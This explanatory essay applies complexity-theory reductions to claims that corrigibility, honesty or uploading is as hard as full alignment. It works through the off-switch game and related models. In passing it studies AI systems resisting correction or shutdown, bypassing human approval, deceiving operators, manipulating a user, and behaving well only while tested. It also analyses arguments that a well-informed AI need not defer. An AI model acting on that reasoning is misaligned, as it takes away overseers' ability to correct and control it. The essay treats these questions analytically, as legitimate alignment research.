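# Membership and hardness in claims that an alignment subproblem is as hard as full alignment

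## What do membership, hardness and completeness mean?

Several writers on AI safety have argued that one part of the alignment problem, such as building an AI that lets people correct it, is as hard as the whole. The alignment problem is, roughly, how to build very capable AI systems whose goals and behaviour people would endorse. These claims are usually modelled on the idea of an NP-complete problem in computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. AI researchers had already borrowed this idea in the 1980s, when Fanya Montalvo coined "AI-complete" for problems that seemed as difficult as making computers as intelligent as people. People discussing alignment on forums later came up with "FAI-complete" for a problem equivalent to creating a "Friendly AI".

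In complexity theory, a problem is complete for a class of problems if it belongs to the class (membership) and every problem in the class reduces to it (hardness). Proving one of these conditions does not prove the other.

### NP and reductions

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about any input of a given kind. "Is this whole number prime?" is a decision problem, and "Is 91 prime?" is one instance of it. A method solves the problem if it answers every instance correctly. Complexity theorists study how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, and they call a method polynomial-time if that number stays below some fixed power of the length. A method that takes n³ steps on an input of length n needs a million steps when n is 100. One that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, too many for any computer to carry out. P is the class of decision problems that have a polynomial-time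 method.

Most theorists believe that NP is a larger class, but nobody has proved it. In the lecture notes *NP-Completeness*, Mount (2025) defines a problem as being in NP if some extra piece of evidence, called a certificate, makes it possible to check a yes-answer in polynomial time. One example is satisfiability, or SAT, which asks whether a formula that combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" can be made true by some assignment of values to the variables. A formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, too many to try, but someone who is given an assignment that works can check it by plugging it in. NP doesn't require certificates for no-answers, and nobody knows of a short one for SAT.

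In Mount's definition, problem L₁ reduces to problem L₂ if a polynomial-time function f turns every input x of L₁ into an input f(x) of L₂ that has the same answer. Anyone who can solve L₂ can then solve L₁ by computing f(x) and finding its answer. *More Reductions* (2023), slides from another university course, gives a looser definition of reduction, in which an algorithm for L₁ may call a library function for L₂ polynomially many times and do a polynomial amount of other work. "Solver" is a good name for that library function, because the textbook word, "oracle", could be confused with "oracle AI", a proposed AI that only answers questions.

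The looser version allows many questions to the solver and some work to combine the answers. Suppose a solver reports only whether a formula is satisfiable, and someone wants an assignment that satisfies it. They can set the first variable to true and ask whether what remains is satisfiable, switch the variable to false if it is not, and go on to the next variable. After about n calls they have values for all n variables. Proposals to use one AI to build another tend to look more like this than like a single translation.

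In both versions, "L₁ reduces to L₂" means that L₁ is no harder than L₂, apart from the work of translating. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Stephen Cook proved that SAT is NP-complete, using an argument that covers all of the infinitely many problems in NP. As Mount sketches it, every problem in NP comes with a program that checks certificates, a computer runs that program on logic circuits, and a (very long) formula can describe what the circuits do. The bits of the unknown certificate become the formula's variables, so the formula is satisfiable exactly when some certificate passes the check. Since Cook's proof, one reduction is enough to show that a new problem is NP-hard, because if SAT reduces to it, then everything in NP does too, by way of SAT.

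### From 3-SAT to independent set

Cook's result also covers a restricted form, 3-SAT, in which the formula is a string of clauses joined by "and", and each clause joins exactly three literals by "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. Mount uses 3-SAT to prove that independent set, a problem about graphs, is NP-complete. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. The problem is to decide, for a graph and a number k, whether the graph has k vertices with no edge between any two. Mount gives the example of a host who wants to invite k friends to a party when some pairs of friends do not get along.

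Proving membership takes a few lines. The certificate is a list of k vertices, and confirming that no edge joins any pair of them takes on the order of k² steps.

For hardness, 3-SAT must reduce to independent set. The formula

(x or y or z) and (not-x or y or not-z)

is small enough to translate by hand. Draw one vertex for each literal in each clause, six in all. Join the three vertices of each clause to one another, which gives two triangles. Then draw an edge between any two vertices whose labels contradict each other. Here that means one edge from x to not-x and one from z to not-z. The two vertices labelled y do not conflict, so no edge joins them. Finally set k to the number of clauses, which is 2.

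The formula is satisfiable exactly when this graph has an independent set of size 2, and the proof has to cover both directions. First suppose that some assignment satisfies the formula. Each clause then contains at least one true literal, and choosing one from each clause gives two vertices in different triangles. No edge joins them, because two true literals cannot contradict each other. Now suppose that the graph has an independent set of size 2. A triangle can supply at most one vertex, so the set has exactly one from each. No edge joins these vertices, so their literals do not contradict each other and can both be made true. Any leftover variable can take either value, and both clauses are true. For instance, the pair x and not-z gives x true, z false and y free.

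The translation preserves only the yes-or-no answer, so it doesn't matter that this graph has seven independent sets of size 2 while the formula has six satisfying assignments. The translation also preserves no-answers. For example, there are eight ways to place the negations in a clause over three variables, and a formula with all eight clauses is unsatisfiable because every assignment makes exactly one of them false. Its graph has 24 vertices and no independent set of size 8.

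Mount stresses that the function f has to work without information about whether the formula is satisfiable. The recipe handles every literal in the same way and doesn't involve finding a solution, so all the difficult work is left to the solver for independent set. If the translation instead solved the formula first and then drew a graph to match, the reduction would show nothing about how hard independent set is.

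Independent set is therefore NP-complete, and Mount points out that the two halves of the proof amount to reductions in opposite directions. Because independent set is in NP, it reduces to 3-SAT by Cook's theorem. The triangles and conflict edges give the reduction from 3-SAT to independent set, which does not follow from the first reduction.

### Problems that have only one half

The halting problem is to decide, for a program and its input, whether the program will ever stop. It is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Given a formula, one can quickly write a program that tries each assignment in turn, stops if one satisfies the formula, and otherwise loops forever. That program halts exactly when the formula is satisfiable, though it may take a long time to run. Yet the halting problem is not in NP. A computer can settle any instance of a problem in NP by checking every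 possible certificate, however long that takes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program settles halting for all inputs, so the halting problem is harder than any problem in NP.

Factoring is in NP, but nobody has shown that it is NP-hard. The decision problem is whether a number n has a factor greater than 1 and smaller than k. Such a factor is a short certificate for a yes-answer, because one division checks it. A no-answer also has a short certificate, the complete list of n's prime factors, which is a reason to doubt that factoring is NP-hard. If an NP-hard problem had short certificates for both answers, every problem in NP would too, so every unsatisfiable formula would have a short certificate of its unsatisfiability. Most theorists think that is false.

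Factoring also shows that "hard" in the technical sense differs from "hard" in the ordinary sense. Nobody has published a fast method for factoring on ordinary computers, and RSA encryption is secure only as long as nobody finds one. Decades of failed attempts are evidence that factoring is difficult, but they do not make it NP-hard. Similarly, researchers could struggle with a part of alignment for years without that part being as hard as the whole. NP-hardness compares a problem with other problems, so if someone found a polynomial-time method for SAT, independent set would become easy too but would still be NP-hard.

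A common mistake is to prove a reduction in the wrong direction. For example, the two-colouring problem is to decide whether one can paint each vertex of a graph red or blue so that every edge joins a red vertex to a blue one. To reduce it to SAT, one gives each vertex a variable that is true for red and false for blue, and adds the clauses (i or j) and (not-i or not-j) for every edge between vertices i and j. *SAT vs 3-Color* (Meyer, 2017) does the same with three colours. Two-colouring is easy, even though SAT is famously hard. One can paint any vertex red, its neighbours blue, their neighbours red and so on, start again in any part of the graph not yet reached, and answer no if two neighbours ever get the same colour. The reduction shows only that a SAT solver would be enough to solve two-colouring, not that one is needed.

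Two-colouring and three-colouring both reduce to SAT, so reducing to SAT does not show that a problem is hard. SAT also reduces to three-colouring, which is why Meyer can say that an efficient procedure for one exists if and only if there is one for the other. A reduction from SAT to two-colouring would prove that P equals NP. *Comments on NP-completeness proofs*, a short list of advice for students, lists the "backwards reduction" as a common error, and Mount interrupts his proof to tell readers to note the direction of the reduction.

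Reductions in both directions do not establish difficulty either. *More Reductions* observes that any two of the easy problems in its course, such as two-colouring and finding a stable matching, reduce to each other. This is because a polynomial-time algorithm can solve an easy problem directly, without calling the solver for the other problem. So a reduction is informative only if the work it allows outside the solver is not enough to solve the problem.

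### Full alignment and three of its parts

Alignment problems are not decision problems. Each is a task of building something, and nobody has agreed on what would count as an instance, a certificate or a polynomial amount of work. What does carry over is the logic of direction. A reduction between alignment problems is a stated method that turns a solution of one into a solution of another at limited extra cost. Write A for full alignment and X for a subproblem, meaning some narrower goal. If the class is everything that reduces to full alignment, a choice that needs its own defence, then A takes the place that 3-SAT had above:

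- Membership: X reduces to A. People who could solve full alignment could use the solution to solve X.
- Hardness: A reduces to X. People who could solve X could use the solution to achieve full alignment.

To offer the membership statement as proof of hardness would be the two-colouring mistake again.

Full alignment means building a highly capable AI that would pursue its goals in a way we endorse if nobody supervised it. Suppose a country puts an AI in charge of its hospitals for twenty years and nobody checks on it. If the AI is fully aligned, people who later learn everything it did, and why, will be glad they left it alone.

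Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to let its overseers correct, change or shut it down. *Corrigibility*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, illustrates the difficulty using an AI that collects stamps. Its operators decide that it should collect bottle caps instead. If they succeed in changing it, there will be fewer stamps, so its present preferences give it a reason to stop them or to deceive them about its preferences. A corrigible stamp collector would let them make the change. In a stronger form of corrigibility, the AI would also help, for example by rebuilding its shutdown button after an accident destroyed it. The entry leaves this out of the basic definition because people might prefer an AI to be passive about its own shutdown. A claim about "corrigibility" can therefore concern either form, and the stronger form may well be harder to achieve.

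An AI is honest if it reports what it believes, rather than what its overseers would believe or like to hear. Suppose an AI monitoring a chemical plant has worked out from several sensors that a valve is about to fail, but the gauge the engineers can see is stuck at "normal". If they ask whether the valve is safe, an honest AI says no. It can be wrong about the valve and still be honest, and its honesty doesn't determine what it would do if it were in charge of the plant.

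Ontology identification is the task of finding which parts of an AI's internal model of the world correspond to human concepts. An AI might predict the condition of hospital patients very accurately using thousands of numerical variables, none of them labeled "pain". Before a doctor can tell it to reduce pain, someone has to find the combination of variables that tracks pain rather than, say, how often patients complain.

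### How much does full alignment demand?

People who write about alignment disagree about what it would take to solve the whole problem. Strict standards require an AI that would be safe even with arbitrary power. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes one such standard, "complete alignment", in which superintelligent AIs fully share the values we would endorse after unlimited reflection. By "superintelligent" he means vastly better than human experts at nearly every cognitive task.

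Carlsmith thinks this is more than people need, and his own definition has four conditions. "Safety" means avoiding a loss of control, in which AIs that seek power against the intentions of their users and designers end up as the dominant actors on the planet. "Benefits" means that some people have access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, whether or not they use them. "Creation" means that people have built superintelligent agents, and "Elicitation" means that they can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial capabilities. These conditions don't require the AI to be safe without supervision, or the same methods to work on more capable systems. Safety may depend partly on limits to what the AI is able to do. Carlsmith also explicitly gives up any benefit that requires complete alignment almost by definition, such as telling an AI to rule the world.

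Carlsmith does not discuss completeness, but his definition of full alignment affects how strong a completeness claim is. An AI that accepts correction and carries out its tasks faithfully might meet all four of his conditions, or come close. Yet nobody would want to trust it with the future unsupervised, because its safety depends on people continuing to monitor and correct it. "Corrigibility is as hard as full alignment" is therefore a fairly weak claim by Carlsmith's standard. It is much stronger if full alignment means complete alignment, since someone would still have to turn an AI that accepts correction into one that no longer needs it.

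A solution to the strict standard would probably also satisfy the weaker one, though an AI with perfect values and no disposition to obey might refuse some of its users' requests. If a strict solution does satisfy the weaker standard, hardness shown for the strict standard carries over to the weaker one, because whatever is enough to produce an AI that people can trust with arbitrary power is also enough to meet Carlsmith's four conditions. Membership carries over in the other direction, because if meeting the weaker standard would deliver X, so would meeting the strict one. Neither inference works in reverse. For example, an argument that having an honest AI would let people meet Carlsmith's standard does not show that it would let them build an AI they could stop supervising.

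Some people would deny that these are two different standards. Carlsmith describes an argument that nobody can contain a superintelligent AI with long-term goals, either from outside or through rules built into its motives, and that such an AI will resist correction by default. Its goals would then have to be exactly right from the start, so complete alignment would be the only way to meet his four conditions with such an AI. Carlsmith does not take this for granted. He expects that limits on an AI's options and rule-like motives can both contribute to safety, and he does not want to give up on being able to correct the AI or shut it down. If he is right, the two standards are different problems, and a proof that a subproblem is complete for one would not settle whether it is complete for the other.

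## Do "suffices for full alignment" and "requires full alignment" say different things?

People who argue about alignment subproblems seldom talk of reductions. They say that an honest AI would be enough for full alignment, or that nobody can build a corrigible AI without solving full alignment first. One of these sounds encouraging and the other discouraging, but read strictly they are the same kind of claim. With X for the subproblem and A for full alignment, there are four sentences to keep apart:

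| Sentence | Strict reading | Half of a completeness claim |
|---|---|---|
| X suffices for A | Anyone who has a solution of X has a solution of A | Hardness |
| X requires A | Nobody has a solution of X without a solution of A | Hardness |
| A suffices for X | Anyone who has a solution of A has a solution of X | Membership |
| A requires X | Nobody has a solution of A without a solution of X | Membership |

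"X suffices for A" and "X requires A" both exclude only the situation in which people have solved X but not A. "A suffices for X" and "A requires X" both exclude the reverse situation, in which people have solved A but not X.

The entry *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reading of such sentences the standard theory and explains why it fits ordinary English badly. If I opened a locked door without force, I used the key. So using the key was necessary for opening the door, and by the standard theory opening the door was sufficient for using the key. But opening the door didn't cause me to use the key; it is only a reason to think I did. English conditionals usually also convey what depends on what, and what comes first.

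The entry's best example pairs "If he learns to play, I'll buy Lambert a cello" with "Lambert learns to play only if I buy him a cello". The two sentences have the same form under the standard theory, yet someone who means both will never buy the cello. A research group could get stuck in the same way if it plans to use a corrigible AI to reach full alignment, but also believes that it must reach full alignment before it can build a corrigible AI. The two beliefs are logically compatible, but the group can't achieve either goal first.

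### One construction or every solution

In ordinary use, "X suffices for A" means that someone can use a solution to X to build A. One working construction proves this. "X requires A" means that every possible solution to X depends on having A first. Finding A in every known solution does not prove this, because a solution nobody has thought of might not need A.

Mathematicians can prove that a theorem requires an axiom without checking every possible proof of the theorem. *Reverse Mathematics* (2024), also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that they do this by assuming the theorem and deriving the axiom from it. One of its historical examples is the axiom of choice, which says that, given any collection of non-empty sets, there is a way to pick one member from each. Mathematicians use this axiom to prove that every set has an ordering in which each non-empty subset has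 a first member. The theorem also implies the axiom, because if every set has such an ordering, we can order all the members of all the sets in the collection together and pick the first member of each set.

So we prove that the theorem requires the axiom by deriving the axiom from the theorem. Likewise, a construction that turned a solution of X into a solution of A would prove "X requires A" in the strict sense. It would not show that anyone has to solve A first, and it might be a good reason to work on X first.

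Reductions also differ in whether one construction has to work for every solution of X. Computability theorists, who study what machines can compute given unlimited time, have a notion of reduction for each case. They represent a problem by the set of functions that solve it, an approach Sorbi traces to an idea of Kolmogorov's. *Levels of Uniformity* (Kuyper, 2015) describes both notions. In both, A reduces to X if every solution of X can be used to compute a solution of A. Under Muchnik's notion, the machine can be different for each solution of X, while under Medvedev's, a single machine must work for all of them.

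The halting problem shows how much these can differ. Let A be the full list of correct answers to it, one for each program, and let X be the task of producing a list with only finitely many wrong answers. For any one such list, some machine stores the corrections and can repair it, so A reduces to X in Muchnik's sense. But no single machine can repair every such list. It would have to give each answer after reading only a finite beginning of the list, and any finite beginning, however wrong, could be the start of a list with finitely many errors. We could therefore feed the machine made-up beginnings until it answered, and the answer would have to be right. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

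Similarly, perhaps every honest AI could help people build a fully aligned one, but only if they knew that particular AI's blind spots. Then every solution of X would lead to a solution of A in principle, but people with an honest AI might still not know how to proceed.

### Three common errors

Suppose a team builds a medical AI that cares about patients exactly as people would want it to, and as a result it is honest with them. This supports the claim that full alignment suffices for honesty, which is a membership claim. It doesn't show that honesty requires full alignment, because there may be other ways to get honesty. For example, another team might train a system that has no goals concerning patients to report what its internal model contains. Using the medical AI to argue for hardness is like concluding that two-colouring, which is easy, must be hard because it reduces to SAT.

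Another error is to show that X needs part of A and conclude that it needs all of A. LessWrong's *FAI-complete* defines the term by equivalence, and so claims both halves. It argues that "tool AI", a proposed kind of AI that people would use as an instrument, has to be FAI-complete because it must make very complex decisions and could choose catastrophically in many ways. It must decide, for example, how many resources to use and how to display its answers accurately and understandably. These decisions probably do require some of what full alignment requires, such as knowing which resources people would mind losing. But a system could know that and still be unfit to run a country's hospitals for twenty years without supervision. The argument needs a further step, showing that anyone who could build the safe tool could also solve the rest of full alignment.

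People also call X the hard core of alignment because A requires X. That requirement implies that X is no harder than A, since whoever solves A will have solved X too. But it puts no lower limit on the difficulty of X, which may be the easiest part of the whole project. For example, an AI that ran hospitals in an English-speaking country would surely need to understand ordinary requests in English. Today's chatbots already understand most such requests, yet nobody has solved full alignment.

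### Why a plain if-then is too weak

Under the standard theory, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so any two true sentences make a true conditional. The encyclopedia's example is "If elephants have four legs, then the sun is made of gas". Suppose people will one day build both a perfect spam filter and a fully aligned AI. Then "if people build a perfect spam filter, they will build a fully aligned AI" is true, although the filter contributes nothing to alignment. A conditional with a false condition is also true, so if honest AI turned out to be impossible, the claim that honest AI suffices for full alignment would be true but useless.

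Describing reductions as constructions does not help if a construction may include unlimited further research. A construction from spam filtering to full alignment could then ignore the filter and include all the research that full alignment needs. Every solvable problem would reduce to every other, as easy problems do in complexity theory.

Reverse mathematics has the same difficulty and handles it by deriving the axiom within a "base theory", a fixed set of background assumptions. *Set existence principles and closure conditions* (2018) notes that Harvey Friedman, who started the programme in the 1970s, proved his equivalences in a weak base theory. If the base theory could already prove the axiom, it would derive it from any theorem at all. For alignment, the limit on extra work has to serve the same purpose as a weak base theory, so the work allowed must be clearly less than A would take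 without X. A full reduction would need other things besides this limit.

### The same reduction can be good or bad news

Let c(A) be the least amount of research that would solve full alignment starting from what people know today, let c(X) be the same for the subproblem, and let t be the work of turning a solution of X into a solution of A. Solving X and then doing the translation is one way to solve A, so

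c(A) ≤ c(X) + t.

An optimist reads this inequality as an upper limit on c(A). If an honest AI would take 100 researcher-years and the translation 50, then full alignment takes at most 150. A pessimist reads it as a lower limit on c(X), since it also implies that c(X) ≥ c(A) − t. If full alignment would take at least 1,000 researcher-years and the translation takes 50, then an honest AI takes at least 950. (All these numbers are invented.) Both readings use the same reduction, so deciding between them takes separate evidence about how hard X or A is. A large t would also make the pessimist's limit nearly useless. If the translation took 990 researcher-years, an honest AI might take only 10.

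Complexity theory has examples of both readings. The reduction from SAT to independent set is evidence that independent set has no fast method, because decades of work have produced none for SAT. A reduction from SAT to two-colouring would give a fast method for SAT, because two-colouring already has one.

Mikhail Samin's *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), a reply to an optimistic essay, puts both readings into one sentence. Samin argues that aligning superhuman systems takes a certain amount of hard, high-level thinking, and that any system able to do that much in a short time is itself superhuman. He calls the problem of aligning such a system "alignment-complete". He thinks solving any problem of this kind would essentially solve alignment down the line, but would take a lot of hard human work. The claim that one solution would essentially solve alignment is a reduction,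 while the claim about the work required is a separate estimate of difficulty and needs its own support.

Readers disputed that estimate. One objected that any solution to alignment is alignment-complete by definition, so the term is uninformative. That is fair if "alignment-complete" just means "enough to solve alignment", but the question of which systems would be enough remains open. The same reader imagined a superhuman theorem prover that people use to solve important mathematical problems within alignment, and asked why such a narrow AI should be as hard to get as a safe general one, since each lemma in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be easier than the whole proof. Samin replied to a similar point from someone else that a specialised AI can speed up this research only as much as random mathematicians can, because it can't do the part that takes the hardest thinking. In terms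 of the inequality, he was saying that t is large for a theorem prover. If so, the prover may be easy to build, but it doesn't contradict his claim, which is about systems that leave little work to do afterwards. A better objection for those systems is that checking work often takes less time than producing it, as a reader pointed out using the example of peer review. This is a reason to think that people could supervise an automated researcher with much less effort than doing the research themselves, which would make c(X) smaller than Samin believes.

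The evidence about c(A) is also weaker than the evidence about SAT. A LessWrong comment, *How are the following for "new, intuitively compelling insights"?*, objects to comparing alignment with the P versus NP question because complexity theorists can build on proofs, while alignment researchers build on assumptions, any of which could be wrong. Its example is the assumption that human values come from an intricate process specific to our evolutionary history. If that is false, full alignment may be easier than many people think, and a reduction from A to X would then give little reason to think X is hard.

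### Alignment and uploading

The forum post *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* argues for a reduction in each direction. It looks for a "hard core", an obstacle common to all approaches to alignment, and compares this to a complete problem. It warns that a problem can be complete for unclear reasons, so finding one may not be illuminating. It starts by defining the alignment problem as building the preferences of an arbitrary human, the "principal", into a smarter machine.

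According to the post, uploading solves this problem. A machine scans the principal's brain and runs a faithful simulation of it, which has her preferences because it works as her brain does. The machine makes the simulation smarter than she is by letting it almost pause time and go away to think. If X is uploading, this is an argument that X suffices for A, which is the hardness half of the claim.

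Even under the post's own definition, uploading does not fully work for an arbitrary human, because some preferences are indexical, meaning that they refer to whoever holds them. If a woman wants to be the one who proves a famous theorem, her upload will want to prove it itself. The post grants that uploading fully works only for people without such preferences. An earlier post on the same idea, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, states with confidence only that a typical upload would care at least a little about its original. It claims near-perfect alignment for some people and not others, and predicts that uploads will drift away from their originals over time unless someone prevents it.

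The gap is wider if A means an AI whose unsupervised conduct people in general would endorse. *3. Uploading*, part of a series on AI and ethics, objects that uploads are not aligned to humans because humans are not aligned to one another. A reader of the earlier post made a similar complaint, asking what the upload of a charming and almost completely amoral chief executive would do. The reply was that people should upload more than ten individuals, so that the decent ones could band together and enforce norms. That might work, but then uploading alone does not suffice, because the construction also needs a way to choose the people and a government for their uploads.

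The post has two arguments for the converse, that alignment brings uploading. One is that nearly any solution to alignment looks like an implicit upload that has been given more time to think. This is an ingredient claim about every solution. The earlier post supports it with the example of an AI that learns what a person wants by observing her. The AI doesn't need to know how she bends her wrist when flossing, but to predict her preferences across very different tasks, it may need a more and more detailed model of her, until the model is a full emulation. The post offers no proof, though it expresses hope for a theorem that an aligned agent must contain a model of its principal. Part of its case is that many smart people have failed to find another convincing plan, but this is evidence only about the routes people have tried.

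The word "implicit" also weakens the argument. A model could predict what a woman would want in any situation without being able to live on as her. Counting such a model as an upload makes the converse easier to believe, but the converse then no longer yields the scanned and running brain that the argument for hardness started from.

The other argument constructs a solution to uploading from a solution to alignment. The writer would want an aligned machine to upload him, so it would do so, and he says the converse "seems to hold in my case". The argument is stronger than that phrase suggests, because a solution that works for any principal lets the builders choose one who wants to be uploaded. The machine must also be capable enough to invent the scanner. But the same reasoning shows that curing a disease reduces to alignment, if a capable machine could find the cure, so it is weak evidence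 of any special connection between alignment and uploading.

The post then says that brain scanning is apparently decades behind AI, so it redefines the "full" alignment problem as building an intelligent machine that quickly learns to share a person's preferences without damaging them on the way. The construction from alignment to uploading still works under this definition, because such a machine could still develop a scanner. But the argument for hardness fails, because scanning a brain does not produce a machine that learns preferences. The earlier post mentions a possible repair, in which uploads do alignment research at perhaps a hundred times human speed. Unless someone limits how much research the uploads may do, this is again just an if-then statement.

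The post's own candidate for the hard core is a difficulty in reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system is trained by trying actions and receiving rewards. A machine may have to become competent before it can learn what a person wants, and a competent machine can interfere with attempts to correct it. The post says that establishing this as the hard core would require showing that it affects "all (known) paths" to a solution. Scanning a brain would avoid the difficulty, but the post rules it out because the technology is too far away. Showing that all known paths are affected would support "A requires X" for those paths, where X is now a training method that the machine cannot subvert. Hardness would need an argument that such a method is enough for full alignment. The post begins one by observing that people normally cope with flawed learning by deploying a system, seeing what goes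 wrong and patching it. If the machine never interfered, they could keep doing this indefinitely, but someone would still have to show that the patching eventually produces a machine they could stop supervising.

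## Would solving full alignment also solve the subproblem?

Writers who call a subproblem as hard as full alignment mostly argue for hardness and take membership for granted, since it seems obvious that solving the whole problem would solve its parts. But membership means belonging to some class of problems, and nobody has settled which class these claims are about.

### Three candidate classes

Limiting an AI's side effects is a good test case. *Corrigibility* gives the example of telling an AI to paint all cars pink and wanting it to do only that, without side effects such as toxic paint running into the groundwater. It suggests that this problem could be FAI-complete, because which side effects are acceptable depends only on our desires. If an AI cures cancer, for example, people will invest less in cancer research, and the AI has to know why they funded it to recognize that the drop is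 harmless.

The class could be defined as everything that reduces to full alignment. Limiting side effects probably belongs to it, since a fully aligned AI would know which side effects people mind. Complexity theory defines a similar class for graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their vertices. That class contains every problem that reduces to graph isomorphism, and a problem in the class is complete if graph isomorphism also reduces to it. If full alignment takes the place of graph isomorphism, "complete" means the same as "FAI-complete". The drawback is that the alignment class is so broad that it probably includes curing cancer.

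The closest match to NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions people can check. Membership in this class doesn't depend on full alignment. For example, anyone can check that the cars are pink, but checking that nothing else has changed is much harder. Full alignment may itself fall outside the class, because people would have to confirm how an AI will behave over twenty years without supervision, and an AI with other aims could behave well for as long as it expected tests. If so, full alignment could at most be hard for the class, as the halting problem is for NP, but not complete for it.

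The class could also consist of the parts that every solution to alignment must include. Limiting side effects is then probably not a member, since a fully aligned AI might change a great deal with our approval. Finding human concepts inside an AI's model of the world is a stronger candidate, but so are easy things like understanding ordinary requests. If "must include" means only that whenever alignment is solved, the subproblem is solved too, this class would be the same as the class of everything that reduces to full alignment. In the ordinary sense, it is narrower and leaves out the cure for cancer.

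The class of all problems that reduce to full alignment best fits claims of FAI-completeness. Membership is then the claim that X reduces to A. This could mean either that a fully aligned AI would itself be corrigible or honest, or that people could use a fully aligned AI to build another system that is. The second can be true without the first, just as a chef who never follows recipes can still write one for other people.

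### The off-switch game

The best-known reason to expect an aligned AI to be corrigible comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In its model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can take an action it has in mind, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Being off is worth 0.

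Suppose that, as far as the robot can tell, the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.

If the robot waits and the human judges correctly, she allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The paper's first theorem is that waiting beats the next best option by the smaller of the benefit the robot expects from cases where the action is good (here 7) and the harm it expects to avoid in cases where the action is bad (here 3). Neither amount can be negative, so a robot dealing with a rational human never has a reason to disable its off switch.

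The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot learns. With these payoffs it is 3 when the robot is 70% sure that the action is good, 1 at 90%, 0.1 at 99% and 0 once the robot is certain. If the human makes the wrong choice one time in ten, whichever choice is right, waiting is worth 1 less than if she never erred. Waiting is still better than acting when the robot is 70% sure (6 against 4), but it is worse at 95% (8.5 against 9), and a robot that is certain does worse by 1 if it waits. In this example, the robot should defer only while the human is less likely to be wrong than it is.

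Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the limiting case, in which a robot that is certain of the human's preferences does best by waiting only if she is rational. In their example, an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The robot also needs some assumption about how rational the human is. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that nobody can infer both her preferences and her rationality from her behaviour alone, since the same behaviour could be a good way to pursue one goal or a poor way to pursue another.

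Designers could preserve deference by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this reduces how much good the robot can do, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. It would be odd to call such a robot fully aligned, since it serves people less well than it could.

An AI that knows exactly what people want might still defer to them because they know something it doesn't. Yet private information can also be a reason not to defer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an example about deleting files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version its code will work on. Old code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, where it fails harmlessly.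 New code is worth 5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, which it crashes. All four combinations are equally likely. If the AI always waits for her approval, the human should allow the code only on the new system, and the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the AI runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code.

In this example, the human makes no mistakes and the AI shares her payoffs, yet the AI should sometimes bypass her. This result depends on limited communication, because if the AI could tell her everything it had observed, she could make every decision herself with no loss in payoff.

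### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that in the original game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about her preferences. If there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn from them and only then decide. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from a website that explained topics in mathematics and alignment, develops this possibility into a general objection.

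In its example, an AI thinks any one of three goals could be the right one. While it is pursuing one of them, its programmers start walking towards the shutdown button, and it infers that this goal is wrong. It can't tell which of the other two is right. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a compromise between those two would score 40 out of 100 on the right goal, while the programmers, who know the right goal, would score 60 if they took over. Shutting down is then better than compromising. But if the AI could stay on, study people until it knew the right goal and then score 95, that would be better than either option. An AI that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown now.

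The article argues against trying to give the AI doubts that no observation could settle. The AI defers only because it believes that people act in ways that serve the right goal, and if they do, watching them will reveal that goal. If its doubts really were impossible to settle, the AI would eventually average over the remaining goals and pursue the average as if it were fixed.

The Arbital article does not discuss membership, but its argument is relevant to it. If the AI finishes learning with a wrong goal, it resists correction like any other AI with a wrong goal, but it was never fully aligned. An AI that learns what people really value is fully aligned, and it still has no reason to defer to people who make more mistakes than it does. The article accepts that people could let such an AI improve itself as fast as it liked. Full alignment would therefore make corrigibility unnecessary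 without providing it.

Perhaps people would never endorse an AI that ignored an order to stop, in which case full alignment would include corrigibility by definition. A model in Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) helps to test this idea. They distinguish an AI that shuts down when the user says so from one that shuts down whenever this would be better for the user. In one example, a chatbot manipulates its user, works out what the user values, and then does the reverse of what the user asks, but it still stops whenever stopping is better for the user. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, the same policy would score −1, worse than the 0 for shutting down. So a strong enough wish for obedience can make disobedience count as misalignment.

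For most people, control over an AI is one value among many. If a panicking official ordered the hospital AI to shut down during hundreds of operations, an AI that weighed everything people care about might finish the operations first, and people might later be glad that it did. A corrigible AI would let the official shut it down. However, Carey and Everitt prove that, under certain conditions, an AI can shut down whenever it should only if it lets the user give an informed instruction and then follows it. One condition is that the AI remains uncertain about the user's values, so their result agrees with the off-switch game.

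*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a different reason for doubt. It sets out five criteria for corrigibility, which go back to a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. It proves that an AI that maximises the total of a single reward cannot meet all five in every environment where it can shut down or rewrite its own rewards. If a fully aligned AI maximises one overall measure of what people value, it would therefore fail at least one criterion in some of these environments. The paper instead proposes several rewards in a strict order of priority, with safety ahead of the task.

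### Is a good value learner corrigible enough?

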